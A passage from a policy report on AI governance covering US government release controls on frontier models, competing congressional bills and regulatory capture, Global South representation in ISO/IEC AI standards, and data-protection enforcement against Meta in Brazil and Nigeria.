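Anthropic also said it would give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, a significant amount of computing power for testing and research, and threat reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier work. But if future developers have to make similar offers to stay on good terms with the government, few start-ups could afford to.

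OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without waiting for an order. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company was working towards general availability as fast as it could. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

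The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence, regardless of the executive order's wording. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, also called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

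### What the government has kept secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and chose not to publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Parts of the framework have leaked. According to Axios, it covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". During the government's 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, with no single office in charge. A company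 therefore can't be sure in advance whether the framework covers its model, and may not know whom to ask.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that dangerous models could escape review under the executive order if a major developer declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the problem. The order also does not define "covered frontier model."

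Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. That leaves outsiders with little evidence for checking whether the government treats some companies more leniently than others.

The leaked framework leaves out open models and explicitly does not restrict them once released, which does not fit the prediction that release controls will crush them. An American company with a closed model may have to wait while a Chinese developer publishes an open one without seeking US government approval. However, sources told the Daily Signal for *SCOOP* (2026) that the administration might add open models later.

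### Power for incumbents and power for the president

So far, the 2026 controls give little support to the claim that release rules entrench the largest companies. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was the first to lose a product under the controls. Its models were off the market for nearly three weeks while its competitors kept selling theirs. The controls next disrupted OpenAI's launch. Smaller developers probably fall outside the framework.

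They give a good deal of support to a different worry, that control over AI will pass to the president. The Center for American Progress says secrecy would let a president name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and the centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but nobody outside the process could tell a legitimate refusal from a corrupt one.

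The two risks require different protections. Exempting small companies and keeping reviews inexpensive would help newcomers compete. These measures would not stop a president from favouring one large company over another, and might make favouritism easier, because fewer companies would be subject to review and a small group is easier to pressure. Protection against the executive requires published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a judge who can overrule the decision.

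A weak law does not provide those either. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to one company at a time. This is the best argument for a statute, even for people who distrust regulators, because the government has already blocked a model without one. The executive branch has continued to add demands, and the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

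### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
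|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| How the government can stop it | By blocking a dangerous model | By withholding the approval every advanced model needs | By an order from the Commerce Secretary |
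| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Binding standards, and liability for harm to third parties |

Under MONITOR, a model needs approval before release, whereas under FRONTIER and SAFE AI it can generally be released unless someone intervenes. This difference matters most if the regulator has too few staff, which would delay companies under MONITOR but let risky models through under FRONTIER or SAFE AI. Discussing another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a release check is effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release.

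The funding for testing would also differ. Developers would probably pay the independent organisations under FRONTIER and MONITOR, as companies pay their financial auditors, and an auditor that depends on five possible clients has reason to keep them happy. Government evaluators, as in SAFE AI, would presumably cost taxpayers more and developers less. The institute thinks government testing could be both faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs.

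SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A small company whose models do no damage would pay only for insurance, but a single serious accident that a large company would survive could bankrupt it. People harmed by a model would gain the right to sue, which a licence does not give them.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so the executive would gain power about a year and a half before most of the law's ordinary duties applied.

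FRONTIER has changed a lot since July. The original version, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It based developers' duties on their size, and one of its sponsors said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Of the three bills, only SAFE AI has a Republican backer, and it has just one.

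### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have required outside evaluations of frontier models without requiring the evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

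The draft was a surprise partly because of what Anthropic had proposed in June. In a public framework, Anthropic (2026) asked Congress to require independent tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models, and it discussed licensing evaluators. It also wanted federal law to displace state rules only on matters that Congress had specifically taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, with any doubt resolved in favour of the states. Complying with the federal law would not have protected a company from claims under state law. If the rewritten clause follows that framework, it could still displace parts of SB 53 but should leave most other state AI laws in place.

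In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The Commerce Department stopped Fable with a letter. Under the draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, and a report about flaws that older models could also find would probably not have been enough.

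Safety advocates have reason to dislike that standard, because a model may already be on thousands of computers by the time a risk is imminent. But the requirement to go to court protects against presidential abuse, a protection the June order lacked. A better bill could keep the court requirement and lower the standard of proof, for example by allowing a short suspension on reasonable evidence and requiring a full hearing within weeks. American courts might require something like this anyway if they decide that a model's output counts as speech.

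In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of safety and consumer groups had set out the terms it would accept. ARI (2026), which signed the letter, lists them as safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and no loss of stronger state laws. The leaked draft would probably have failed to meet at least the first and last of these terms.

### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of capture

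Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a tougher law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

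Amodei supports the wait because he thinks AI is improving faster than developers can learn to make it safe. He opposes a general pause because he thinks developers can build AI safely, and that a pause might let authoritarian states build the most powerful systems first. He wants binding rules because commercial competition pushes companies to take risks, though he also thinks a leading company's example can improve its rivals' habits.

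David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had given his reasons in an October 2025 post on X, where he accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it and of causing a wave of state regulation that was harming start-ups. His criticism applies to AI Stigler's argument that companies that can afford to comply with rules ask for them because their challengers cannot.

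Anthropic does have a position to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that Amodei may be sincere but still does not want him to set the rules. His objection seems sounder than Sacks's because it does not depend on knowing anyone's motives, and it leads to rules that legislators write themselves rather than to no rules.

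Whether the proposed wait would favour Anthropic depends on which companies must wait. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival. If both must wait 75 days after each new model, Anthropic stays three months ahead. If the wait applies only to models above a certain capability, the rival can catch up while Anthropic waits. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's competitors, both welcomed Amodei's September call to slow down. They may share his concern, or they may like a rule that holds back the leader.

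### How to tell capture from concern about safety

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), one of the few studies of industry influence on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These findings reflect what informed people suspect, so they cannot establish how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

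Sacks's theory predicts that Anthropic will seek strict, expensive rules that keep others out, but critics attacked its leaked bill as too mild. The draft is therefore poor evidence for his version of capture. It is better evidence for the version that worried the experts, in which a company publicly supports regulation but privately offers lawmakers something milder. That evidence is still limited, because this is one discussion draft and Anthropic's lawyers may have thought only a modest bill could pass.

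Comparing a company's public positions with the text it gives legislators is still among the most useful tests of whether its support for regulation is sincere, but this requires leaks or disclosure rules. Another test is whether the company supports provisions that would cost it more than its rivals. A sincere advocate should be willing to exempt small developers, fund public evaluators and accept liability for its own models. A company that wants protection from competition will tend to prefer audits that every developer must buy and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws.

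The timing of a company's support for regulation can also help show how much that support means. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Congress was unlikely to pass anything then, and a company risks little by supporting regulation at such a moment. Support means more now that three bills are under consideration, and lobbying records and proposed amendments will show which clauses each company tries to remove.

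Once a law is in force, the evidence should come from how long newcomers wait compared with established companies, how many newcomers give up, and whether the regulator ever refuses a model from a company that helped to write the rules. The secret framework has governed releases for months but has produced no public figures of this kind.

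## International AI standards and the influence of Western states

The United States can delay the release of a frontier model, and the EU can set conditions for selling an AI system anywhere in its market. Most governments can do neither. Their citizens use AI systems from foreign companies, and their own companies often follow rules that foreign institutions wrote. This matters most in the Global South, meaning the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia that have had little part in building frontier AI or writing its rules.

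Suppose a company in Kampala with twelve employees makes an app that records a child's cough and shows a nurse whether pneumonia is likely. At first it sells only to Ugandan clinics. Foreign rules can still affect it through the European market, world trade law and its own customers.

### How rules cross borders

The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, got its name from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that companies apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide under five conditions:

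- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the skill and legal powers to enforce the rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually meets the others too.
- The people the rules protect stay where they are. Investors can move money out of Europe to avoid a financial rule, but a company can't move Europe's consumers.
- Making one product for every market costs less than making a separate European version.

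If the Kampala company wants to sell to German clinics, its app will probably count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the company will have to check and document its training data. It can hardly afford to train two models, so Ugandan children will also get the model that meets European rules.

But the last condition often fails for AI. A developer can change a consent screen or switch off a feature in one region at little cost, as Meta did with its less personalised ads and Apple did with Siri. Rules about training data should spread more easily than rules about settings, because training a large model twice is expensive.

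Governments can also copy EU law directly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes bills in Argentina, Chile and Mexico that sort AI systems by risk, as the AI Act does. The Chilean bill has four levels, from unacceptable risk to no risk.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily. If Uganda wrote its own rules for medical AI and ignored an international standard, an exporting country could challenge them.

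This rule also helped a poorer country, Peru, win a complaint against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a species that lives mainly in European waters, although an international food standard let Peru sell its own species as Peruvian sardines. The agreement recognises that developing countries should not have to use standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. It covers goods, so it is less relevant to a chatbot provided as an online service than to a scanner with AI inside.

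Customers can impose a standard even when no government requires it. The Standard's *Firms told ISO standards key for global trade* reports that Kenyan food exporters were told that certification under ISO 22000, a food safety standard, was vital for entering tightly regulated markets in the Middle East, Europe and Asia. A hospital group in Dubai could similarly ask the Kampala company for an AI certificate, and the company would lose the contract if it refused.

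### The committee that writes AI standards

Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish many of the standards that trade law and customers rely on. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Uganda's bureau of standards or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Since 2018, their joint AI committee, SC 42, has written their general AI standards.

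In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of the AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating and 26 observing members by September 2025, and a third of the member countries were developing countries. When the committee had 39 participating members, five were African (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe) and one, Ecuador, was Latin American. These six countries made up 15% of participating members, while Africa and Latin America contain well over a third of the world's countries.

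Participating members must vote, and each country has one vote, as Diab, the committee's American chair, stresses in a presentation. Under ISO's rules, a draft international standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it. If all 49 participating members voted, 13 could block a draft. Developing countries may therefore have enough votes to stop a standard they dislike, if they agree with one another and notice the problem in time.

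The difficulty is that most of the important choices come before the vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) states that members passed them unanimously unless otherwise noted. By that stage somebody has chosen the project, written the draft and dealt with the comments. The people who lead this work come from a much smaller group of countries than the people who vote on it. The business plan lists 19 posts:

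| National body | Leadership posts |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 |
| United States | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

Developing countries make up a third of the members of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but hold two of the 19 leadership posts (11%), one held by China and one by South Africa. The South African leads a joint group on language processing on behalf of another ISO committee, so SC 42's own appointees include nobody from Africa or Latin America. ANSI, the US standards body, runs the secretariat.

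ISO's page for the committee lists 29 outside organisations that can comment on drafts but not vote. Ten are European, including the European Commission, the European Parliament and the trade union confederation that also sits in on the drafting for the AI Act. None is an African or Latin American regional body. UNESCO and the UN's industrial development agency, also listed, have members worldwide, but neither exists to represent those regions.

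### The cost of taking part

SC 42 had 61 active projects in 2025 and more than 800 experts, an average of about 11 for each of its 75 member countries. Suppose Uganda sends one expert who earns $30,000 a year, spends a fifth of her time on standards and travels to two meetings at $4,000 each. She would cost $14,000 a year and could perhaps follow three projects properly. To follow all 61 at that rate, Uganda would need about 20 experts and some $280,000 a year, an amount Microsoft could easily afford.

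About half of the roughly 250 people at a typical meeting join online, which saves them the fare but still takes working time. The committee held six of its first 15 full meetings entirely online and the others in Beijing, Sunnyvale, Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi. Experts from Africa and Latin America had to travel to another continent to attend any of these in person.

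The AI standards committee's parent, ISO/IEC JTC 1, covers information technology as a whole and met in São Paulo in May 2026. The meeting record lists 25 participating members, including Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa, and one observer, Peru (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). A year earlier, the record of the Singapore meeting also listed Ethiopia, Libya, Rwanda and the Dominican Republic as observers (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). Attendance at one meeting is weak evidence, but countries with small budgets are probably the most likely to miss meetings.

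Richer members do offer help. ANSI's *Argentina and AI Standards Workshop Agenda* lists a talk by a Microsoft director on AI standards and how best to take part in developing them. ANSI and its Argentine counterpart were then to discuss how to support local participants. Newcomers need this kind of training and Microsoft's staff know the subject, but Microsoft was teaching them how to influence standards that will cover Microsoft itself.

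African officials have held senior positions elsewhere in the system. The Star's *Kenya champions global trade standards at ISO assembly in Kigali* (2025) names a Kenyan former president of ISO and a Kenyan who chairs its committee on conformity assessment, which writes the rules for inspectors and certifiers. That committee now has a joint group with SC 42 on certifying AI systems. A country with few AI companies can therefore gain influence over the standards by investing in people for many years, as Kenya has.

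### What a company does to get an AI certificate

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work but not for how accurate or fair a particular system must be.

The Kampala company would first write a policy on AI and put someone in charge of it. It would list what could go wrong, such as the app missing pneumonia in very young babies, and assess the effects on the children and their families. An annex to the standard contains 38 controls on matters such as data quality and fault reporting. The company would choose the ones it needs and write down why it left out the rest. It would then check its own work regularly and correct any problems it found.

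If the company wanted a certificate, it would pay an outside auditor to examine all this, with shorter checks in the following years. The auditor must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 finished in July 2025. Companies in a country without an accredited AI auditor have to hire one from abroad. If the audit cost $15,000, a company with $200,000 in revenue would spend 7.5% of that revenue on it.

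AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, argues that African countries should adopt such standards because they help companies compete abroad and can accommodate different principles and values. The second point is largely correct, because the standard lets the company decide what counts as an unfair result and so does not impose a European or American definition on Uganda. It also gives the company a lot of discretion, as debiasing does, and a nurse who sees the certificate still doesn't know how often the app is wrong.

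An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company access to the European market. The standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, while the EU's AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. A company that exports to both Dubai and Berlin may therefore have to prove in two different ways that it manages its AI responsibly.

### The argument that imported rules create dependence

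Okolo and Raji write about what they call the Global Majority, roughly the countries of the Global South. They describe a cycle in which money and technical skill give a few states and companies control over the rules, and that control protects their lead. Countries outside the cycle use systems trained on Western data, which often fail in local conditions, and then adopt rules that address the problems of the countries that produced the systems.

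The African Union's 2024 AI strategy reflects different priorities from the EU's AI Act. It sorts the risks of AI into four groups: environmental harm, system faults such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values. The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. If a data centre took the water that a town depended on, the African strategy would treat that as one of the main risks of AI. Under the AI Act, the water use would not make the AI system running there high-risk.

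A government that copied the AI Act's categories could add environmental rules, but it would already have used scarce drafting time and political attention on categories chosen by others. It would also need auditors, testing laboratories and lawyers who understood the imported law, and might have to hire them from the countries that wrote it. These problems are the strongest part of the argument about dependence because they apply even when the foreign law is well written.

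The argument is weaker at explaining why the gap exists. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. Neither fact results from AI rules. If SC 42 and the AI Act disappeared, Uganda would still rent computing power from the same companies. Imported rules can add to this dependence, but Uganda would need electricity, chips and engineers to end it.

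In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) found that African governments paid little attention to dependence on foreign technology or the concentration of power. The study covered 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union. Every strategy treated AI primarily as a way to develop the economy, although Kenya's also discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms.

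This suggests that scholars and campaigners care more about dependence than ministers do. Ministers may also avoid the subject in public because they don't want to alarm investors, and the sample covers only public statements. Iluobe and Selvan treat ministers' silence as a failing, and cite research on how large technology companies influence which issues reach the agenda. But they judge governments partly by how much those governments discuss AI safety, including the risk of advanced systems pursuing harmful goals. A health minister in a country without enough nurses could reasonably consider AI safety a foreign priority too.

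### A clinic without a reliable connection

The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 include monitoring a system while people use it and recording what it does. This is easy for a company whose software runs on its own servers, because every request passes through them and the company can see within minutes that a new version has started to make mistakes.

The pneumonia app has to run on a nurse's phone because the clinic has no reliable internet. The phone stores the results and sends them when the nurse visits town on Friday. Suppose the clinic sees eight children with pneumonia a day, and an update on Monday makes the app miss one case in five instead of one in twenty. By Friday evening, when the company is only starting to find out, the app will have missed eight cases instead of two.

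An auditor whose other clients all run cloud services might treat the delay as a failure. If the company then makes the app work only with a live connection, it will get the certificate, but the clinic will no longer be able to use the app. A standard written with help from people in rural health services might instead require the company to test each update on a few phones first, keep the old version ready on the device, and limit how long a phone may go without reporting.

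Okolo and Raji propose working groups to examine how AI standards can work with poor connections and to suggest ways to store and process data with little bandwidth. ISO/IEC 42001 is already flexible enough to allow an offline design if a company can justify it. The risk lies in what auditors come to expect and in the more detailed standards that SC 42 is now writing, including a series on testing AI systems. If her bureau could spare her, an expert from Uganda could raise the problem while those standards are still drafts.

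### How Western the system is

China also influences international AI standards, and by some reports it is now the most active participant in ISO and IEC. It hosted SC 42's first meeting, and one of its experts leads the group on computational methods. Okolo and Raji cite figures in which China holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents and the United States 14.2%. Many Chinese patents apply only in China, so the gap in influence is smaller than these figures suggest, but the technology behind the standards is not purely Western.

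Patents matter more for some of the committee's standards than for others. Companies can follow a standard that requires them to write a policy without using anyone's patented invention. But if a standard specified a patented method of compressing models, the patent owner could charge everyone who followed it, usually on terms the owner had promised to keep reasonable. A Chinese company could earn those fees as easily as an American one.

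"Western" therefore describes the committee's leadership fairly well, apart from Japan, but it poorly describes who has power over AI standards in general. It makes little practical difference to the Kampala company whether a requirement it can't meet came from Washington or Beijing. The leading countries all have a large technology industry that can pay people to attend meetings.

### Foreign rules that governments choose

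Some countries follow rules made elsewhere without being obliged to. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay have signed up to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, although they are not members. A small government can save years of drafting this way and reassure foreign investors. It might lose some investment if it refused, so the choice is not entirely free, though the same is true of most foreign policy decisions.

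Governments also choose among the available models. The Santiago Declaration, which Latin American and Caribbean governments issued in 2023, follows the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, to which nearly every country belongs. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide in 2024 with three levels of risk and case studies that companies can copy. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, but none had signed it by July 2025. These countries' documents differ more than they would if everyone else simply adopted Europe's rules.

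Different rules can also serve the same purpose. For example, one country could require a lender to test its scoring system for bias before using it. Another could give every refused applicant the right to a human review, and make the lender publish how often reviewers overturn refusals. Both rules can expose discrimination against women, but the second requires fewer statisticians.

World trade law already requires governments to consider accepting another country's technical regulations as equivalent to their own if those regulations achieve the same aims. If European regulators did this for AI, the Kampala company could show them that it had met a suitable Ugandan rule. They would need to trust the Ugandan authority that checked the company's compliance, so equivalence works only between countries that can enforce their rules. It would still help a small exporter more than another set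 of shared principles would.

### The India summit and the UN dialogue

In 2024 a UN advisory body found that every G7 member had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives outside the UN, while about a hundred countries had joined none (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect*). Chesterman was the advisory body's main researcher.

Britain hosted the first of the best-known AI summits in 2023, South Korea the second and France the third. African states held a separate summit in Rwanda in April 2025, where 49 of the African Union's 55 members backed a common declaration and organisers proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa.

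In February 2026 India became the first country in the Global South to host the main series of AI summits. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African research group on digital policy, notes that organisers presented the summit as a chance for southern countries to cooperate. African representatives had taken part in the working groups that prepared it, but Nalwoga found a "stark representation gap" at the summit itself and doubted that Africa could influence what came next. Hosting gave more say over the agenda to India, which is not a typical developing country in AI, but did much less for states that lacked the money or the companies to fill a delegation.

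The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. Every member state may take part in the dialogue, which fixes the most obvious fault of the earlier initiatives. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Under the founding resolution, its two co-chairs summarise the discussion. Governments do not vote on rules, and nothing the dialogue produces is binding on companies.

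Groups from the Global South used the dialogue to record their complaints. The *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research centre, warned that AI was developing in a way that could benefit "a handful of powerful states, actors, and private interests". It also warned that Africa could be left with the environmental harms, including other countries' discarded equipment.

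A Latin American position paper published by Globethics (2026) put the region's share of world AI investment at barely 1.12% and listed "still scarce representation" in standards bodies among the gaps to close. It also reported large differences within the region. Uruguay, for example, scored well ahead of several neighbours on an index of AI and democratic values. Countries that differ this much will not always want the same standard, which makes it harder for them to vote together.

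In December 2025, the standards organisations ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunication agency issued a joint statement in Seoul. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists more public and private help with building AI skills among the statement's commitments. Training is useful, as the Argentine workshop showed, but a trained expert still needs an employer who will pay for her time. Okolo and Raji's proposals go further because they include dedicated funding for participation and rotating leadership of working groups with real decision-making power. A fund of $1.4 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training a single frontier model, would pay for 100 experts like the Ugandan one.

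Even fair representation would leave much of the problem unsolved. Chesterman argues that governments still control markets and infrastructure, while a few companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Delegates to SC 42 and the UN dialogue do not vote on these decisions. He recalls that when governments discussed stronger global institutions at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for them.

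Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, argues that no major regime combines global reach, technological power and human rights. The EU protects human rights in its laws, which many countries copy, but it has few leading AI companies. The United States has the companies and much of the computing power, but no general federal law that protects people from harmful uses of AI. China has the technology and growing influence over standards, but its government uses AI to watch its citizens. The Council of Europe's convention puts human rights first, but had only 16 signatories in mid-2025.

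A Global South government therefore can't get everything it might want by choosing one bloc's rules over another's. It could try to meet some of Bradford's conditions with its neighbours. The African Union's members have more than a billion people, and a common rule on medical AI would be harder for a foreign company to ignore than 55 separate ones. But only 37% of Africans are online, so for now many companies could still do without the African market. The Union's AI strategy also isn't binding on its members.

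## Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya enforce their own data laws

A government with little say in international standards can still act against a foreign company that handles its citizens' data. Brazil passed a general data protection law in 2018, Kenya in 2019 and Nigeria in 2023, and all three borrowed heavily from the GDPR. Authorities and courts in the three countries have since used their own laws against Meta and Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes, although critics of the Brussels effect would expect laws modelled on the GDPR to serve European priorities more than local ones.

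### Brazil's order against AI training

In late June 2024 a new privacy policy allowed Meta to train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts. According to the legal site Migalhas, the consumer group Idec asked Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, to intervene. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop. According to a law firm's summary, Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024), the order covered all Meta's products and protected people who did not use them. It therefore covered people like the landlord in the chatbot letter, whose details appear in someone else's writing.

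The ANPD had not finished investigating, but Brazilian law lets it act early to prevent serious harm. The agency found signs that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest, because the posts might contain sensitive data. It also thought Meta had told people too little, made it too hard to refuse, and failed to protect children's data properly. The advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil welcomed the reasoning in *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024).

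Disobeying the order would have cost Meta 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. That was about $9,000 a day, or about $3.3 million a year. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority upheld its order but gave Meta more time to prove that it had complied, according to the same source.

Later that month Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The order concerned training, so Meta could probably have kept the features running. It may have switched them off out of caution, or to make Brazilians notice what they had lost because of the order.

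The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days, because Meta had agreed to tell people how it was using their data. Reuters' *Brazil* (2024) reports that from 3 September the company notified users by email and in its apps, and let them refuse that use. Meta still could not use data from the accounts of under-18s while the investigation continued.

Brazilian users gained a warning and a usable way to opt out. Meta had already notified its users in the EU, so part of this only brought Brazilians up to the European level. Meta can still train on adults' public posts by default, so if one adult in twenty refuses, it can use the posts of the other nineteen. A notice inside Instagram also does little for people who have never had an account, whom the original order had protected too.

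### Nigeria's competition case against Meta

In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users worldwide to accept a new privacy policy or lose the service. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) and the country's data protection authority began investigating that May. In July 2024 the FCCPC fined Meta and WhatsApp $220 million.

*Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), an analysis by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, highlights that the FCCPC treated a breach of data protection law as an abuse of a dominant position. Germany's competition authority had done the same in the Facebook case, but the FCCPC could apply competition, consumer and data protection rules in a single decision, whereas European authorities had examined the same conduct separately. The German authority waited more than four years for the EU's highest court to confirm that it could use privacy law in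 this way, while a Nigerian tribunal settled the equivalent question in nine months.

The FCCPC also accused Meta of discriminating against Nigerians by giving them less control over their data than users in other countries with similar laws. The Brussels effect had not brought Europe's better terms to Nigerians, so Nigeria used its own law to demand equal treatment.

The tribunal ruled on 25 April 2025. FCCPC's *Violations* (2025) reports that it upheld the penalty and nearly all the findings, but set aside one of the commission's orders for lacking a sufficient legal basis. Meta had to stop sharing Nigerians' WhatsApp data with Facebook and other companies without explicit consent, and return to its 2016 data-sharing terms, according to News Central's *Tribunal Upholds $220 Million Fine Against Meta and WhatsApp in Nigeria* (2025). Meta had 60 days to pay the penalty.

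Meta said it would appeal. The deadline for paying the fine passed in June, but by August Techpoint Africa (2025) could not establish whether the company had paid. The ruling shows that a Nigerian authority can win such a case, but not that WhatsApp stopped sharing users' data with Facebook.

### The threat to leave Nigeria

Nigeria's data protection authority, the NDPC, also brought its own case against Meta over behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements according to what people do online. In February 2025 it ordered the company to pay $32.8 million and change how it handled the data of more than 60 million people. This order and a penalty from the advertising regulator brought Meta's Nigerian fines to about $290 million. Meta warned that it might have to shut down its services in the country.

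The FCCPC's *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025) called the warning a calculated attempt to turn the public against the competition authority. It added that Meta had faced similar penalties in Texas, the EU and elsewhere without ever threatening to leave. However, Meta had warned in its annual report for 2021 that it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it could no longer send data to the United States. It went further in Canada, where it began blocking news on both networks in August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law.

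Whether such a threat is credible depends on what the company would lose by leaving. If Meta earned $3 a year from each of 60 million Nigerians, leaving would cost it $180 million in revenue every year. Fines of $290 million equal about 19 months of that revenue, but Meta would pay them only once, so the fines alone would be a poor reason to leave.

The NDPC's other demands gave Meta a better reason to resist. The authority wanted to approve transfers of personal data out of Nigeria, which would be difficult for a company that runs one worldwide network from servers abroad. If Nigeria succeeded, other governments might ask for the same.

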